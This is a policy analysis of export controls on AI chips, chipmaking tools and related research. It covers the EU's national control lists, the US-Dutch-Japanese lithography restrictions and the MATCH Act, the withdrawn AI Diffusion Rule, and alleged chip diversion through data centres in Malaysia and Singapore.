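In September 2024 the United States gave other countries an incentive to match its export controls. *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) put new controls on certain quantum, chipmaking and 3D-printing items, and created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. BIS publishes a table showing which countries qualify for each item. If Denmark, for example, controls a type of quantum computer in the same way as the United States, BIS can list Denmark beside that item, and American exporters can then ship it there without a licence.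 Laboratories and companies in countries that haven't adopted the control have to wait for a licence.

BIS can quickly change the eligibility table for its advanced-technology license exception. The table began with only a small group of countries, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Expands Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor Tech to Secure Industry Leadership* (2024). Within two weeks, BIS added Denmark, Finland and Japan for some items, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Updates Eligibility Table for New Advanced Tech License Exception* (2024) reports. Washington can offer the exception as a reward for cooperation, which is easier for a partner's parliament to accept than the veto Washington held over other countries' exports under CoCom. But the exception doesn't cover AI chips, and it means little to a country that buys few of the listed items.

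The EU's export-control regulation gives all 27 member states one common list, but the Commission can add an item only if the states have accepted a matching commitment in one of the international regimes. While Russia blocked such commitments, states turned to Article 9 of the regulation, which lets each add items on its own for reasons of public security or human rights. Other members may then apply that state's controls to their own exporters, and the Commission collects the national lists for this purpose, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains. As a result, an item could need a licence in one member state but not in another.

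In May 2025 all the EU member states told the Commission that they had accepted further export-control commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", although Wassenaar itself had adopted none of them. The Commission decided that the commitments counted anyway and wrote them into the EU control list that took effect that November. They appear in a new "500 series" of EU-only entries, which covers quantum computers, chipmaking tools and very fast chips. This is a generous reading of the law, but the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states sit, could each have objected and did not. In July 2026 the Commission argued for keeping its power to update the list for another five years.

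The 2025 changes took about six months to go from commitment to law, although the Commission had proposed the method in a white paper in January 2024. The Commission repeated the process in 2026, and the new list took effect on 20 November.

The 2025 entry covered chips with a TPP of at least 6,000. The 2026 list's entry adds data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, if their performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Nvidia's A100, the 2020 predecessor of the H100, has a TPP of about 5,000 and an area of 826 square millimetres. Its density is therefore about 6.0, so exporters now need a licence for it, which they didn't under the 2025 entry. The American chip rules of October 2023 use the same 1,600 and 5.92 thresholds, so the two sides' controls have moved much closer together.

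Norway plans to follow the EU's controls although it is not a member, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026). But licensing remains national, so the Dutch, German and Polish authorities can reach different decisions about the same buyer. Few AI chips originate in Europe, so for data centres in Southeast Asia, the EU's control-list entries matter mostly because they restrict resale from European warehouses and set a precedent for acting without Russia's consent.

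### Which powers the allies lack

In 2023, the Dutch and Japanese governments restricted chipmaking tools that the Wassenaar Arrangement does not cover. Benson and Linafelter's claim that the two governments cannot control such items therefore can't be right as stated. Allen and Goldston write that the Dutch used Article 9 and Japan used a 1949 foreign-trade law, and they conclude that American allies can generally add advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to their national control lists.

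What the allies lack are the powers that American officials use alongside the list. The table summarises Allen and Goldston's survey of March 2025.

| Power | United States | EU states | Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control goods outside the international lists | Yes | Yes, nationally | Yes |
| Stop sales to a named foreign organisation | Entity List | Only through sanctions | Yes, but narrower |
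| Control unlisted goods because of their use | Includes advanced chipmaking in China | Weapons of mass destruction and military use, possibly more | Weapons of mass destruction and military use |
| Control services by citizens and companies under export law | Includes advanced chipmaking in China | Weapons of mass destruction only | Weapons of mass destruction only |
| Control foreign-made goods that use national technology | Foreign direct product rule | No real equivalent | No real equivalent |

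China, by contrast, has built close copies of several American powers since 2020, including its own version of the Entity List.

If the partners found a company in Jakarta buying equipment for a Chinese military contractor, BIS could name the company and stop American sales to it within weeks. Germany could not stop German sales this way unless the whole EU agreed to sanction the company. Allied governments can also stop unlisted dual-use goods going to military users in a country under an arms embargo. The EU has had an arms embargo on China since 1989, so this power might cover a military data centre in Chengdu, but it would not cover one in Jakarta because Indonesia is under no arms embargo.

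A control list that doesn't cover foreign production is also easy to sidestep. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for shipments of hydrogen fluoride and other chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Allen and Goldston cite a World Bank study which found that Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries.

Kevin Wolf, who ran American export controls under President Obama, has argued since 2022 for a new plurilateral regime and has urged Japan and South Korea to establish the legal authority and staffing needed to take part. More authority would not be enough on its own. The Dutch and Japanese cases suggest that governments find the authority they need when they want to use it, but it is harder to predict how often they will want to.

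### Rented compute and published research

When ByteDance rents an H100 in Johor, no listed item crosses a border, so the export lists of Japan and the EU do not apply. Allied controls on services do not cover the rental either, because they apply only to weapons of mass destruction. The United States worked around this gap in November 2026 by attaching conditions to the sale of the chip, which works because American companies design most of the chips.

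Lists also leave out public knowledge. The EU list covers "technology", meaning the information required to develop, produce or use a listed item. But *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research, defined as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". American rules have similar exemptions. A British university and China Telecom can therefore publish a machine learning paper together without a licence.

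Strider and SCSP propose restrictions on research partnerships that would address this gap. Of the 28 data-centre organisations that had done AI research with a Five Eyes or Japanese partner, 18 (64%) had also worked with a PLA-affiliated institute, compared with 7 of the other 290 (about 2%).

Most of that contrast probably reflects which organisations do research at all. The 318 organisations in the sample include 77 government bodies, mostly local governments and agencies that run high-tech zones, and only 13 universities or research institutes. An organisation that publishes many AI papers tends to have co-authors of every kind. Strider and SCSP do not show that the same project had both allied and military partners, and they trace no joint paper to a weapon or to a data centre abroad.

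The evidence on money and staff is more useful, because a government can ask a university who pays for a laboratory much more easily than it can police the authorship of papers. iFLYTEK, a Chinese speech-recognition company, has two AI subsidiaries in Japan and a joint research centre with a British organisation, and it has funded a machine-learning laboratory at a Canadian university. It also runs a joint laboratory on language models with the Harbin Institute of Technology, which hosts defence laboratories and is under American sanctions. Huawei's AI research arm has offices in London, Toronto, Montreal and Edmonton.

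### National research-security rules

Several partners already restrict research ties, and each does it differently:

- **Canada** has since May 2024 refused federal grants in sensitive fields, including AI, if a researcher on the project has ties to any of about 100 named foreign institutions. Most are Chinese, and the Harbin Institute of Technology is one of them.
- **Britain** makes many foreign students and researchers in sensitive subjects obtain security clearance before they apply for a visa.
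- **Japan** has since 2022 treated giving controlled technology to a resident under strong foreign-government influence as an export.
- **Australia** passed a law in 2024 under which people need a permit to pass controlled technology to many foreign citizens even inside the country, with an exception for fundamental research.
- **The United States** bars members of "malign" foreign talent-recruitment programmes from federal research awards, and expects universities with large federal budgets to run research-security programmes.

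The EU issued a recommendation in 2024, which its members may ignore.

These rules have gaps. Canada's applies only to federally funded projects, so it doesn't cover a professor with company funding. Britain's screens researchers who come to the UK but not their co-authors who stay in China. Japan's and Australia's depend on whether the technology is controlled, and most AI algorithms are not on a control list. According to American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, the ENFORCE Act, a bill in Congress, could go further by letting BIS require American AI laboratories to carry out security checks before they work with laboratories linked to the Chinese military.

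If the partners want to coordinate, the easiest step would be to share a list of institutions like the one Canada has. Names are simpler to agree on than definitions of risky research, and universities can check them without security expertise. The list would have to be short. If it followed Strider's broad PLA label and cut off Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities, it would end a large amount of ordinary academic work with some of China's strongest AI departments. Allied scientists also learn from joint research, and anyone in China can read a published paper regardless of who wrote it. Restrictions can protect only what never gets published, such as data, unfinished methods and the training of people.

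### Withholding software updates

Finally, Strider and SCSP propose using China's dependence on foreign software. They want the United States and its allies to license critical tools for training AI models and running data centres, and to "restrict or condition updates, patches, and technical support" at military-linked or dual-use facilities.

Their evidence comes from the Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center, which advertises military services. In 2023 it used 49 programs from foreign developers and 11 from Chinese developers. American developers supplied 22 of the foreign programs, and British, German and French developers supplied three each. The programs included compilers, which turn code into instructions for a chip, and tools for machine learning, fluid dynamics and electromagnetics.

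The count is a weak measure of dependence, because Strider and SCSP don't say how many of the programs are open source. Some of the most widely used tools in these fields are open source, including the GCC and LLVM compilers, OpenFOAM for fluid dynamics and PyTorch for machine learning. Their developers publish updates to everyone and cannot withhold them from one data centre. The software's licences also let a Chinese company copy the code and maintain its own version. The EU list exempts software in the public domain, so the partners would have to change a basic rule of export control before they could require an export licence.

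In October 2024, the maintainers of Linux, the open-source operating system that runs most servers, removed about a dozen Russians from their official list, citing compliance with sanctions, but Russian companies could still download and run Linux.

Commercial software gives the partners more leverage. In 2020 MathWorks, an American company, cut off the Harbin Institute of Technology's access to MATLAB, a standard engineering program, after the United States added the university to its Entity List. In May 2025 BIS told the leading suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It lifted the requirement in July as part of a trade truce in which Beijing agreed to ease its controls on rare earths. The episode suggests that specialised software is valuable enough to bargain with, but it also gave Chinese customers a reason to look for domestic replacements.

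Cutting off updates works more slowly than cutting off access. A program with a permanent licence keeps running without updates, while one that has to check in with the vendor's server can stop at once. Withholding security patches can also harm other people, because criminals can take over an unpatched server and use it for attacks. In a Chinese-owned data centre in Jakarta, the first victims would probably be Indonesian customers, and their government would have a new reason to distrust American suppliers.

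Software gives the partners the least leverage over centres abroad that use Ascend chips, where they need it most, because those centres can run on Huawei's own software and open-source tools. Centres with Nvidia chips depend on Nvidia's proprietary software, but the United States already has leverage over them through the chips. "Dual-use facility" is also too broad a target, since almost any data centre can serve both a bank and an army.

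A narrower version might work inside China. The partners could refuse licences and support for commercial engineering software at centres that openly sell military services, as Chengdu's does. French and German companies sell competing simulation programs, so they could replace American suppliers if only the United States imposed a ban. EU controls on military end uses in embargoed countries might let France and Germany join in without a new law.

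## How did the United States, the Netherlands and Japan align controls on chipmaking tools?

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have spent years trying to keep advanced chipmaking machines out of the Chinese factories that supply data centres. Refusing software updates to a data centre in Chengdu, by contrast, has not been tried.

American rules stop TSMC and other foreign manufacturers from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, so Huawei needs factories inside China. The most important belong to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the country's largest chipmaker. A factory builds a chip in dozens of layers. For each layer, deposition machines lay down a thin film, lithography machines print a pattern with light, and etching machines cut the pattern into the film. ASML of the Netherlands dominates lithography. Applied Materials, Lam Research and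 KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan lead in most of the other steps. Chinese companies make some of these tools, but Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* finds no Chinese machine that can match, in volume production, the foreign lithography machines SMIC uses for its best chips.

Controls on these tools also affect data centres abroad, because they limit how many Ascend chips Huawei can spare for export.

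### The first block and the rules of October 2022

ASML's most advanced machines print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light. In the best DUV machines, called immersion machines, the light passes through a film of water, which sharpens the pattern.

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. American officials lobbied against the sale, the government let the licence lapse in 2019, and no Chinese chipmaker has ever received an EUV machine. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) describes the lapse as a last-minute block under heavy American pressure. The Dutch government needed no new law to stop the sale, because the Wassenaar Arrangement's list already covered EUV machines.

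Chinese factories were still buying deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of American tools to Chinese factories that made advanced chips, and barred American citizens and residents from supporting those factories. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA had to pull their engineers out. ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers, but it could still send Dutch engineers and Dutch-made machines. The United States had restricted its own companies before any ally had promised to follow, which created a risk that foreign suppliers would replace them.

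### The understanding of January 2023

Officials from the three governments reached an understanding in Washington on 27 January 2023. They published no text, and each ally then wrote its own rules under its own law.

Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment on 23 July 2023, including tools for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. The rule did not mention China, but China was not among the 42 friendly countries exempted from the strictest procedure. The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September and required licences for ASML's more precise immersion machines, those with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less. Overlay measures how accurately a machine aligns one layer of a chip with the next.

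Two slightly less precise ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, fell outside the Dutch rule, although Chinese factories could also use them to make advanced chips. In October 2023 the United States claimed jurisdiction over these machines if they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced Chinese factory. It waived the claim for machines from countries that required their own licence. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring a licence for both models, so ASML applied to The Hague instead of Washington.

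BIS used the same approach on a larger scale in December 2024. It extended the foreign direct product rule to many chipmaking tools made abroad, but exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. Toolmakers exporting from South Korea, Singapore or Malaysia got no exemption. The Dutch government widened its own controls again in 2025 to cover more measuring and inspection equipment. The United States has not substantively updated its controls on chips and chipmaking tools since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*.

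### Chinese purchases rose

ASML's sales to China more than tripled in the two years after the American rules came out. The figures up to 2024 come from ASML's annual reports. The shares for 2025 and 2026 come from *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026), and the euro amounts beside them are calculated from ASML's total sales.

| Year | ASML's sales to China | Share of its total sales |
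|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €2.9 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | €7.3 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | €10.2 billion | 36% |
| 2025 | about €9.5 billion | 29% |
| 2026 (expected) | about €9 billion | about 20% |

China's share falls in the last two rows mostly because of the boom in orders from everyone else. In euros, ASML still expects to sell about three times as much to China in 2026 as it did in 2022.

The share of sales that Japan's Tokyo Electron made in China also rose, from about a quarter in the year to March 2023 to more than 40% in the following year. China's spending on chipmaking equipment from all countries rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to almost $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI.

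Some of this was stockpiling, which the allies' timetable made easy. The Dutch government announced its rule in March 2023, put it into force in September and let ASML ship some of the restricted machines until the end of the year. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. ASML said it was filling old orders that it had been too busy to deliver, mostly for factories making ordinary chips. That is plausible, but it makes little difference because a factory can use the same machine to make ordinary or advanced chips.

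China kept buying after the stockpiling window closed. IO+ puts Chinese purchases of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 at more than $13 billion. VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”* reports that China had imported 343 DUV machines from ASML by the start of 2026 and that its own industry could make only about five a year.

### What China made with the machines

A factory without EUV can still print very fine patterns by splitting one layer into several exposures on a DUV machine, a technique called multiple patterning. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, so the factory makes fewer chips and throws away a larger share of them.

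SMIC used this method for the 7-nanometre processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, which went on sale in August 2023, three days before the Dutch rule took effect. TSMC had been making chips of that generation since 2018. SMIC now also makes processors for the Ascend line. In September 2026 the memory maker ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) began mass production of fifth-generation memory chips in the same way, according to VietTimes. That could ease Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which CXMT would build by stacking such chips.

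The controls did not stop China from making advanced chips, but they probably reduced the number it made. Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, even counting the Huawei chips that contain TSMC processors. It is hard to say how much of the shortfall comes from the tool controls, because separate American restrictions on high-bandwidth memory also limit Huawei's production. The EUV block is the tool control most likely to have contributed, because it is the only measure China has been unable to evade through purchases.

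### Servicing the machines already sold

A lithography machine needs regular calibration, spare parts and software updates. Multiple patterning increases this need because it works the machine harder and small errors add up from one exposure to the next.

American toolmakers may not service equipment in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may, even when their governments would no longer let them sell the same machine there. ChinaTalk calls this "a major gap in export controls". The gap exists partly for commercial reasons and partly for legal ones. Dutch and Japanese officials can require licences for spare parts and controlled software, but their controls on services do not cover commercial maintenance, so neither government has a ready-made way to stop it.

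If servicing stopped, China couldn't replace the machines quickly. At five machines a year, Chinese industry would need almost 70 years to match the 343 from ASML, although output would presumably grow and only some of the 343 make advanced chips. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein, quoted in Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*, think a bill now before Congress could freeze China's advanced chipmaking at its current level, partly by making maintenance almost impossible.

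### What the MATCH Act would do

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the House and Senate in April 2026. The bill would give allied governments a deadline to match American controls and would apply American law to their companies if the governments missed it.

The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) covers tools that China cannot make in high volume and at comparable quality. It names all DUV immersion machines "regardless of overlay", which would remove the overlay threshold that the Dutch set in 2023. It also names equipment for cryogenic etching (etching at very low temperatures), for depositing cobalt, and for making the vertical connections in stacked memory. The bill would end sales of these tools to anywhere in China, except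 to existing factories that foreign companies own.

The bill would also require allies to refuse licences for all goods and servicing to China's advanced factories, to its toolmakers, and to any plant that belongs or ever belonged to SMIC, CXMT, Huawei, Hua Hong or Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC). The ban would extend to any company that has a joint research agreement with one of these firms. Supporters want to stop Chinese firms from buying equipment for an older factory and later moving it to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

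The deadline would work as follows:

1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, American officials list the tools and factories. They start negotiating with the allies at once.
2. Within 150 days, they either certify to Congress that every supplier country has matched the controls or name those that have not. They can extend this once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete and verifiable steps.
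3. For the countries they name, they apply American controls to the tools directly, or restrict the use of essential American parts inside them.
4. If a country later adopts the controls, they can lift the American ones. They must reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the country has weakened its rules.

The bill would let Washington claim jurisdiction over almost any chipmaking tool. A foreign product would be eligible for American control if it had any controlled American content or contained a chip presumably made with American technology. Every modern chipmaking tool contains chips, so an ASML machine could need an American licence because of an ordinary controller on one of its circuit boards.

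### How the text changed

For the committee debate in April, the bill's sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered a milder replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee later approved the bill.

| | Original House bill | April substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
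| Licences for listed tools | Always refused | Normally refused ("presumption of denial") |
| Servicing at covered factories | Needs a licence, always refused | Needs a licence |
| Chinese chipmakers singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Cryogenic etching tools | Named | Not named |

The amended bill's countrywide ban covers DUV lithography and every tool for which the United States or an ally already normally refuses licences to China. Tom's Hardware understood the amendment to leave DUV lithography as the only countrywide ban.

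Both House texts of the bill expire after five years, so ChinaTalk overstates its permanence when it describes the bill as carving the controls "into stone", beyond the reach of any future president. Both texts would still outlast the current administration, which has considered loosening chip controls.

According to Zhang, the Senate's version kept the allies' 150-day deadline and the refusal of servicing licences. On 3 December 2026 the MATCH Act passed the same final step as the Chip Security Act towards inclusion in the annual defence bill. Eastland reports a late concession that would let toolmakers such as ASML service restricted machines with American permission. Press reports still gave the allies' deadline as 150 days, which would run out by the end of May 2027 if the president signed the bill in December.

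The deadline looks short because, even with both governments willing, Japan took 177 days after the January 2023 understanding to bring its rules into force, and the Netherlands took 217. The 240 days in the April substitute would have been enough for both.

### What ASML could lose

Estimates of the cost to ASML depend on what they include. IO+ says commentators usually cite $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year in servicing revenue, but that up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales could be at risk. JPMorgan analysts expect ASML's 2028 revenue to be about 10% lower if the bill passes, according to the investor analysis *ASML Aktie* (2026). China now accounts for about twice that share of ASML's sales.

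By these figures, the December concession on servicing would protect at most about a sixth of the Chinese business. It might protect much less because, as tradingcenter.it's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act* points out, the right to apply for a licence does not guarantee getting one.

ASML could absorb the loss more easily now than in 2023. It expects revenue of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026 and doesn't think it can meet all its customers' demand in 2027 or 2028. Other customers would probably buy some of the machines that China couldn't. Servicing income would be harder to replace, since it comes from machines already in Chinese factories.

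### The Dutch objections

The Dutch government objects above all to how the United States is pursuing new export controls. By June, its ministers had travelled to Washington twice about a US bill to curb ASML's exports. NL Times described the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as mainly irritated by the new attempt to force countries not to export to China (*Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November the government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). A week later, Sjoerdsma told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026).

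The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, criticised the bill during a visit to Beijing on 25 November. The Dutch and Chinese governments then issued a declaration reaffirming their own consultations on export controls, according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*. The newspaper played up the quarrel, but the visit was still a diplomatic gain for China. Nearly four years earlier, Dutch officials had been in Washington negotiating controls on China.

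The dispute then spread to the rest of the EU. On 30 November the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, told reporters that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and said that European controls had no leaks. The claim about leaks is defensible if a leak means a breach of European rules, but the sponsors complain that the rules themselves allow ASML to sell older immersion machines and service newer ones.

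France and Ireland backed the Dutch, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in ASML dispute with US*. But Šefčovič privately urged ministers to keep their criticism quiet for fear of a reaction in Washington, the Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos reported, citing Politico. The newspaper also says European governments had assumed for months that President Trump's transactional approach to chip controls would stop the bill. When Brussels complained, the White House replied that the bill was Congress's idea. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and planned to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE*.

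Japan has been much quieter, although the bill would also restrict Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron. Its contacts in Congress left the impression that the sponsors might compromise on some of the broader provisions.

### Does pressure work on allies?

Supporters of the MATCH Act think allies have had long enough to align their controls. The sponsors present the bill partly as a matter of fair competition, because American toolmakers gave up their business with China's advanced factories in 2022 while foreign competitors kept part of theirs. FDD Action, an advocacy group that backs the bill, calls DUV lithography China's "single most controllable choke point" in AI. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argues that ASML will lose the Chinese market anyway, because Beijing will use ASML's machines to build an industry that replaces the company.

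Critics accept that China wants to replace ASML but think a ban would speed up that effort. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made this argument in October, and he has an obvious interest in it. Other critics warn that Chinese engineers who could no longer get their scanners serviced would take them apart and copy them. China has been subsidising its own lithography for years, so a ban would add to an already strong motive. It would also guarantee Chinese toolmakers a large home market, which they have lacked while ASML could still sell there.

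The Dutch also have reason to doubt that Washington holds itself to the same standard. The Trump administration let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds, while members of Congress were asking ASML to stop selling older machines there. Nvidia has since stopped those sales, and the defence package would ban the next generation of chips for at least 18 months, so this complaint would be weaker if the package passed.

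Past American pressure produced alignment. The Dutch let the EUV licence lapse after American lobbying, and they took over licensing of the 1970i and 1980i after Washington had claimed that power. Adopting their own control on those two machines let the Dutch end the American claim and keep the final decision on each licence. The MATCH Act would also let allies end the American controls by adopting their own, but its terms would dictate the decision on nearly every application. That is probably why the Dutch have resisted it more strongly than anything BIS did in 2023 or 2024.

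Earlier deals also came out of private talks between governments, but the Dutch cannot bargain with Congress in the same way. The White House can truthfully say that the bill isn't its own, and officials who want an agreement may find the threat useful because they can offer to call off the American controls. But an ally that gives in to a public deadline has to explain this to its parliament.

This experience applies only partly to data centres abroad. Three countries make nearly all the important chipmaking tools, so Washington had to persuade only two other governments, both of which depend on American technology and military protection. Malaysia and Indonesia have fewer such ties to the United States and can buy Chinese equipment if American terms become too demanding.

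Even the Netherlands may not comply with the bill. On 4 December Sjoerdsma rejected the compromise on servicing and said his government would consider how to resist enforcement if the bill became law.

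## What can be done about data centres in third countries?

Data centres in Malaysia or Thailand are harder to control than lithography machines. Washington could press the Netherlands because one Dutch company makes the machines, but dozens of companies own the data centres, and the host governments have no duty to enforce American export law. The United States has mostly acted alone on this problem. Since January 2025 it has tried to cap the number of AI chips that most countries could buy, warned companies everywhere against using Huawei's chips, and then required sellers of American chips to find out who rents them.

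### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into three groups of countries, as Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, explained on ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*:

- The United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, Britain and the Netherlands, could buy AI chips almost freely.
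- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none.
- Everyone else, including Malaysia and Singapore, could buy a limited amount.

Each country in this middle group could import chips with a combined performance of up to 790 million TPP through 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap was equivalent to about 49,900 H100s.

Several exceptions loosened the cap. A customer could buy 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, according to an analysis of American chip rules in National Law Review (2026). Companies could also apply for approved status, which would exempt their chips from the country's cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). An approved company from the middle group could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years. An approved company from an allied country could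 put up to 7% of its worldwide AI capacity in any one middle-group country, according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

For operators without that status, the cap was tight. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said on the same podcast that Malaysia had been adding about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years. Fifty thousand H100s need only about 74 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the Nusajaya campus in Johor alone now has almost twelve times the compute the cap would have allowed Malaysia.

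The rule favoured American cloud companies, which were well placed to get approved status. That was partly deliberate. The Biden White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

The rule limited where chips could go but barely restricted who could use them remotely. Heim pointed out that a Chinese company could still log in to chips in Malaysia. BIS did try to cover the largest training jobs by putting export controls on the weights of advanced closed models, the numbers that store what a model has learned. It then presumed that some cloud services for Chinese developers would lead to an illegal export of such weights, according to Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025). But the control applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a level that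 Heim said no publicly available model had reached, so most renting would have continued as before.

### Why Washington dropped the caps

The Trump administration never enforced the rule. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Two days earlier, BIS announced it would withdraw the rule. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* reports that BIS argued the rule burdened industry unnecessarily and "stifled American innovation". BIS also objected to "downgrading" dozens of countries "to second-tier status", according to the risk-data company Kharon.

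The complaint about status was partly justified. Iceland, Israel and much of the EU were in the middle group, so a NATO member such as Poland faced the same cap as Malaysia.

BIS had no replacement ready and did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026. It also gave up a bargaining tool, the only part of the rule that rewarded host governments for cooperating. A middle-group government could have doubled its cap to about 100,000 chips by aligning its export controls and technology security with those of the United States.

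### The warning about Huawei's chips

On the day it abandoned the caps, BIS warned that using Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, "risks violating" American export rules. It told companies to check with their suppliers that the chips had every required authorisation, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). Violators could face fines, prison and the loss of export privileges, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* notes.

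BIS relied on the foreign direct product rule. Chipmakers use American tools or software to make Ascend chips, so BIS presumes that they needed an American licence and didn't have one. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use or service an item that they know was part of a violation. BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" broke American rules, but it soon dropped those words.

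Six days after the warning, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that her country would be the first to run Ascend servers on a national scale, with 3,000 units by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later without giving a reason. Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia, and the trade ministry described the project as a private venture.

The project was small by Johor's standards. Its 3,000 units would equal about 2,400 H100s if each was a single Ascend 910C chip, or about 19,000 if each was an eight-chip server.

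The timing suggests that fear of Washington's reaction played a part in the withdrawal, though no Malaysian official has confirmed it. The episode is only weak evidence that the warning works in general, because a minister speaking for a national project has to consider relations with the United States. A private operator that buys nothing from America could install the same chips without announcing it, and the Ascend chips since reported in Malaysia may have arrived that way.

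### What Malaysia and Singapore did next

In July 2025 the Commerce Department was drafting limits on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Decoder's *US government plans new AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand*. On 14 July Malaysia began requiring a permit for every export, transshipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips. It used a "catch-all" power in its Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which lets officials control goods not on the national list, according to Mondaq's *Post-Recission* (2025).

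The permit covers only chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it. The same article describes engineers from a Chinese company who carried 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia, trained their models there on American chips and planned to take the results home. The chips stayed in Malaysia, so the company would not have needed a permit.

In February 2025 prosecutors in Singapore charged two Singaporeans and a Chinese national with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The law minister, K. Shanmugam, said the cases involved servers worth about $390 million that had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and that investigators did not yet know whether Malaysia was the final destination.

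The choice of charge matters because Singapore's government says it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls. Lying to a supplier is a crime in Singapore whether or not American law restricts the chips. But a fraud charge requires a lie, so Singaporean prosecutors would have had no case if a buyer had openly told the supplier that it would rent its servers to ByteDance.

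### What went unnoticed at Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). American officials suspect it of diverting some of the chips to China. Megaspeed denies this and says its business is lawful, and the allegation remains unproven.

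In the contracts that C4ADS found, Chinese universities paid about $30,000 per restricted chip. At that price, $4.8 billion would buy 160,000 chips. Newer chips cost more, so the true number is probably lower, but even 100,000 would be twice what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed all of Malaysia without special approval.

The Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to a CNN report cited in ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* asserts that an earlier American smuggling inquiry ended when Nvidia intervened. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has faced criticism because his department did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

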